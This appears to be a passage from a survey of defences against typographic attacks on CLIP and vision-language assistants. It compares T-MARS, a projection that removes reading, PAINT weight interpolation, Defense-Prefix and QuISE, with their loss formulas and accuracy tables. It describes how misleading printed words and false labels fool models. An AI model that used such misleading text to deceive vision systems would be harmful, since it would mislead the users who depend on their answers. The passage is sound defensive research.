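| The scene; the text is unrelated | 9.8 | 89 | 71 |
| Both the scene and the text | 19.1 | 22 | 48 |
| Only the text | 20.7 | 8 | 7 |
| Nothing | 3.7 | 100 | 29 |

T-MARS finds the areas of each picture that contain text and fills them with the average colour of their surroundings. It then computes the CLIP similarity between the masked picture and its caption, and discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. Training uses the original pictures. CLIP filters usually favour captions that repeat text in the picture, and the masking counteracts this bias.

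Maini and colleagues applied several filters to 64 million LAION pairs and trained a ResNet-50 on each selection, with the same amount of computation. ImageNet accuracy was 26.3% without further filtering, 25.7% with the half of the pairs that had the highest ordinary CLIP scores, 29.1% with text matching and 32.5% with T-MARS. On DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filters on a shared pool of web pairs, accuracy with a pool of 128 million pairs was 33.0% with T-MARS and 27.3% with a CLIP-score filter.

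A smaller experiment shows why to keep pictures whose objects and text both match the caption. Maini and colleagues started with 180,000 pairs from ImageNet-Captions and added more pairs of one kind at a time. Pairs with a matching object raised accuracy by about the same amount whether the picture had matching text, unrelated text or none. Pairs in which only the text matched lowered accuracy about as much as wrong captions did. But the researchers made these pairs by printing the caption on an unrelated picture, so real pictures in which only the text matches, such as book covers, may do less harm.

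Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS to improve object recognition and did not test it against misleading words. It may not protect well against them, because the image-caption pairs it tries to keep include those in which a word and the object it names appear together in the image. These pairs teach a model to connect the two.

### Removing the word from the embedding

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of computation, so other remedies start from a model that is already trained. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and learned a matrix $W$ that turns each embedding of 512 numbers into a shorter one. Their method applies $W$ to both image and text embeddings before comparing them.

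They trained one matrix to remove reading and another to keep little else. Each training example has five parts: a photograph $p$, its class description $c$, a typed word $w$, a picture $m$ of that word on a white background, and the photograph with the word printed on it, $p_w$. If $\ell(a,b)$ is the contrastive loss for matching $a$ with $b$ after the projection, the full loss for removing reading is

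$$\begin{aligned}L ={}& \ell(p,c)+\ell(p_w,c)+\ell(p_w,p)\\&-\ell(m,w)-\ell(p_w,m)-\ell(p_w,w)+\gamma\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert\end{aligned}$$

The first three terms reward matching a photograph with its class and with its copy, regardless of any word on it. The next three have a minus sign, so training makes written words harder to match. The last term keeps the rows of $W$ close to perpendicular and of length 1. Without it, ImageNet accuracy fell to 12.9%. Reversing the signs of the first six terms gives the loss for the matrix that preserves the ability to read. For both matrices, the researchers got the best results after dropping some of the terms.

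The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, the model had to match a picture of a word or of random letters to the correct typed string from about 20,000 options.

| Test | Original CLIP | Reading kept | Reading removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| The same with a printed word or random letters | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Pictures of English words | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
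| Pictures of random letters | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

The projection that preserves CLIP's ability to read has only 64 dimensions, an eighth as many as the full embedding. On photographs of single words with 1,000 candidates, a projection of this size scored 64.6%, compared with 69.4% for the full embedding, so it retains most of the information CLIP needs to tell written words apart. CLIP can also match random letters that almost certainly never appeared in its training captions, so it must recognise spelling to some extent without relying on meaning.

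The projection that removes reading raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, although the text in its training pictures was all computer-printed. But it lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than 6 points, perhaps because words and objects share some directions in the embedding, so that removing a word's representation also removes part of the object's. Materzyńska and colleagues found evidence of this overlap when they used the image encoder alone to match ImageNet photographs with pictures of the printed class names. The correct name was the closest match for 10.6% of the photographs, compared with 0.1% by chance.

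### Averaging old and new weights

Another option is to train the finished model further on pictures with misleading words. This can damage its other abilities, because the new training does nothing to preserve them. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, reduce the damage by mixing the weights from before and after the extra training. Their method, PAINT, computes

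$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the extra training changes one weight from 0.20 to 0.40, then $\alpha = 0.35$ gives 0.27. Ilharco and colleagues try different values of $\alpha$ on held-out pictures and choose the one with the best average accuracy on the old and new tasks. Often there is a value at which the model has learned most of the new task and forgotten little of the old ones.

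"Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights" tests a repair for typographic attacks, in which written words mislead the model. CLIP was trained to name the scenes in photographs that had wrong class names printed on them, and its new weights were then mixed with the original ones. On 110 photographs of real objects with misleading notes, the mixed ViT-L/14 model was 41 percentage points more accurate than the original, although the extra training had not included those objects' classes. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 point. Larger models were easier to mislead at first, but also easier to repair.

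The main results do not include the effect on reading. Some loss of reading ability is likely, because the printed name was always wrong during the extra training, so the model could improve only by ignoring it. But PAINT can also improve reading. Ilharco and colleagues used it to teach a single model nine tasks together, including recognizing handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. With ViT-L/14, the model's average accuracy was within 0.5 points of that of separate models for each task. Training on misleading names and on reading together might therefore preserve both abilities, but that experiment did not include misleading names.

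### A learned word before the class name

The projection changes both the image and text embeddings, and PAINT changes the image encoder. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* changes only the class descriptions.

CLIP's text encoder receives each word as one or more vectors of learned numbers. Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui, who developed Defense-Prefix, add one invented word with its own vector and place it directly before the class name, for instance between "a photo of a" and "dog". Only this vector changes during training. Let $p$ be the class probabilities with ordinary descriptions and $p'$ those with the invented word. For a picture $x$ of class $y$ and a copy $\bar x$ with a wrong name printed on it, the loss is

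$$L = -\log p'(y \mid \bar x) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p'(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to name the object despite the printed word. The second is zero when both kinds of description give the same probabilities for the ordinary picture, and grows as they diverge. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3. Removing the second term lowered average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 60.9% to 55.4%.

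They also used CLIP's ViT-B/32 to compare their method with the two earlier remedies. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the ten ordinary datasets, on the same datasets with wrong names printed on the images, and on three sets of photographs with misleading notes.

| Remedy | Ordinary pictures | Printed names | Photographs with notes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
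| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The projection looks worse here than in its own study, losing 12 points on ordinary pictures. PAINT was best with printed names but weaker with real notes. The smaller model used here probably explains part of the difference from PAINT's published 41-point gain, since PAINT works better with larger models. The ranking of the methods on real notes is uncertain because two of the three sets have fewer than 200 pictures, and on RTA-100, which has 1,000, the projection and Defense-Prefix were almost equal at 57.6% and 58.0%.

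Defense-Prefix is easy to add to other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. RegionCLIP, for example, finds objects in a picture and names them with CLIP-style descriptions. When Azuma and Matsui printed wrong names on the objects in COCO pictures and gave RegionCLIP the objects' correct positions, Defense-Prefix raised its average precision from 25.0 to 41.0. The score on ordinary pictures stayed about the same. When RegionCLIP also had to find the objects, its average precision with wrong names rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

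The method leaves the image embedding unchanged, so the model can still read. A shop could sort products by type using descriptions with the invented word and recognise brand names using ordinary descriptions, while computing each image embedding only once. But the method needs a list of class descriptions, which an assistant answering open questions does not have.

### Editing the text and asking again

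Only the provider has access to the weights and activations of assistants such as GPT-4.1-mini. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) presents a remedy that works without this access, by changing the picture and comparing the answers.

In the first test, two assistants answered questions about 600 pictures. Their average accuracy was 88.9% without the misleading text and 57.1% with it. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring it or using another font, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. In a second test, replacement words unrelated to the question interfered least.

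QuISE applies this finding in five steps:

1. The assistant answers the question about the original picture. Call this answer $y_0$.
2. The assistant lists the text in the picture, and a separate text-recognition program locates it.
3. The assistant selects the text that could affect its answer. If there is none, QuISE returns $y_0$.
4. QuISE makes two edited pictures. In each, it replaces the selected text with words unrelated to the question and the picture, using different words each time.
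5. The assistant answers the question about both edited pictures, giving $y_1$ and $y_2$.

The final answer is

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if } y_1 = y_2 \text{ and the answer is valid}\\ y_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A refusal or an empty answer doesn't count as valid. If an apple has a note on it that says "iPod", the model should answer "apple" for both edited pictures, and QuISE then replaces the original answer, "iPod", with "apple". If the question is what the note says, the model should give different answers for the two edited pictures, so QuISE keeps the original answer.

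Lu and colleagues tested four assistants on 8,558 pictures with misleading text. The recovery rate is the share of text-caused errors that QuISE corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers that it changes to wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

| Assistant | Accuracy before | Accuracy with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
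| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

More than half of these pictures come from one collection, for which a vision-language model generated the misleading text. The assistants did very badly on that collection, and it accounts for most of the gain. GPT-4.1-mini was already right on 99.1% of *SCAM*'s handwritten notes, so QuISE improved that result by only 0.5 points.

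Telling an assistant to look for suspicious text before answering was much less effective. It recovered 19 to 29% of the errors and had a harm rate of 2.3 to 13.0%.

Lu and colleagues also tested two remedies for CLIP on the same pictures. Defense-Prefix, used with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, recovered 39.3% of the errors and had a harm rate of 3.2%. Switching off attention heads, as Hufe and colleagues do, recovered 57.9% with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and had a harm rate of 1.9%. The newer method, switching off heads, did better on both measures, though the two CLIP models differ in patch size and training data. The comparison does not include the projection or PAINT.

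The harm rates for QuISE understate the harm it does, because Lu and colleagues calculated them only on pictures with misleading text. On 1,000 ordinary questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept 80.5% of its original score. QuISE can spoil a correct answer only when both edited pictures lead to the same wrong answer, so this must have happened fairly often.

Comparing two answers preserves much more of a model's reading ability than relying on one. Qwen2.5-VL kept 40.5% of its reading score with a single edited picture and 83.2% when its answers to three edited pictures had to agree, but the recovery rate fell from 73.9% to 72.4%. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it raised accuracy on misleading pictures by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but preserved far less of the reading score.

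Across 9,006 answers about ordinary pictures that required no reading, QuISE turned no correct answer into a wrong one. The remaining drawback is the extra computation, since the assistant has to answer up to three times, select the relevant text and check the replacement words.

### When writing should count

Whether a word in an image is useful depends on the question. The name on a medicine bottle doesn't help to tell whether the object is a bottle or a box, but it is the best evidence of which medicine is inside. Only some of the remedies can take this into account.

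| Remedy | When it suppresses writing | Effect on reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training without text | Always | Probably a large loss |
| Projection that removes reading | Always | Almost complete loss |
| PAINT | Always | Not reported in the main results |
| Switching off heads | Always, or when a head is unusually active | Often a large loss |
| Defense-Prefix | When the user adds the invented word | None without the invented word |
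| QuISE | When the edited pictures lead to the same answer | Loss of about a fifth |

T-MARS is not in the table because it selects training pairs mainly to improve object recognition. More detailed class descriptions can also reduce the errors and, like Defense-Prefix, they leave the choice to the user.

Deciding once whether a model should read text works well for a classifier with a fixed purpose, such as ignoring writing when sorting fruit or reading addresses when sorting letters. A company could also use one model for objects and a separate program for text, as *Less is More* suggests, but it would still need a way to decide which result to use when they disagree.

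Even the adaptive head suppression of Liu and colleagues also removes helpful writing, and suppressing correct labels can cost more than it gains. Suppose that 1% of a shop's pictures contain a misleading word and 30% contain a helpful one. If a remedy raises accuracy by 20 points on the first group and lowers it by 2 points on the second, the overall change is

$$0.01 \times 20 - 0.30 \times 2 = -0.4 \text{ points}$$

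The remedy would make the shop's system slightly worse, although it would look good in a test with misleading words.

QuISE comes closest to deciding separately for each question whether to use the writing. In effect, it ignores the writing when the rest of the picture is enough for a consistent answer, and otherwise keeps the original answer. This rule is sensible for an apple with a note on it, but it fails when an object looks like something else. If a jar of white crystals is labeled "salt", an assistant might answer "sugar" for both edited pictures, and QuISE would replace the right answer with a wrong one.

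The rule also offers no protection when the answer appears only in the writing. The label is usually the only evidence of the dose in a picture of a medicine bottle, so if someone has put a false label on it, a remedy that preserves reading won't stop the model from reporting the false dose.
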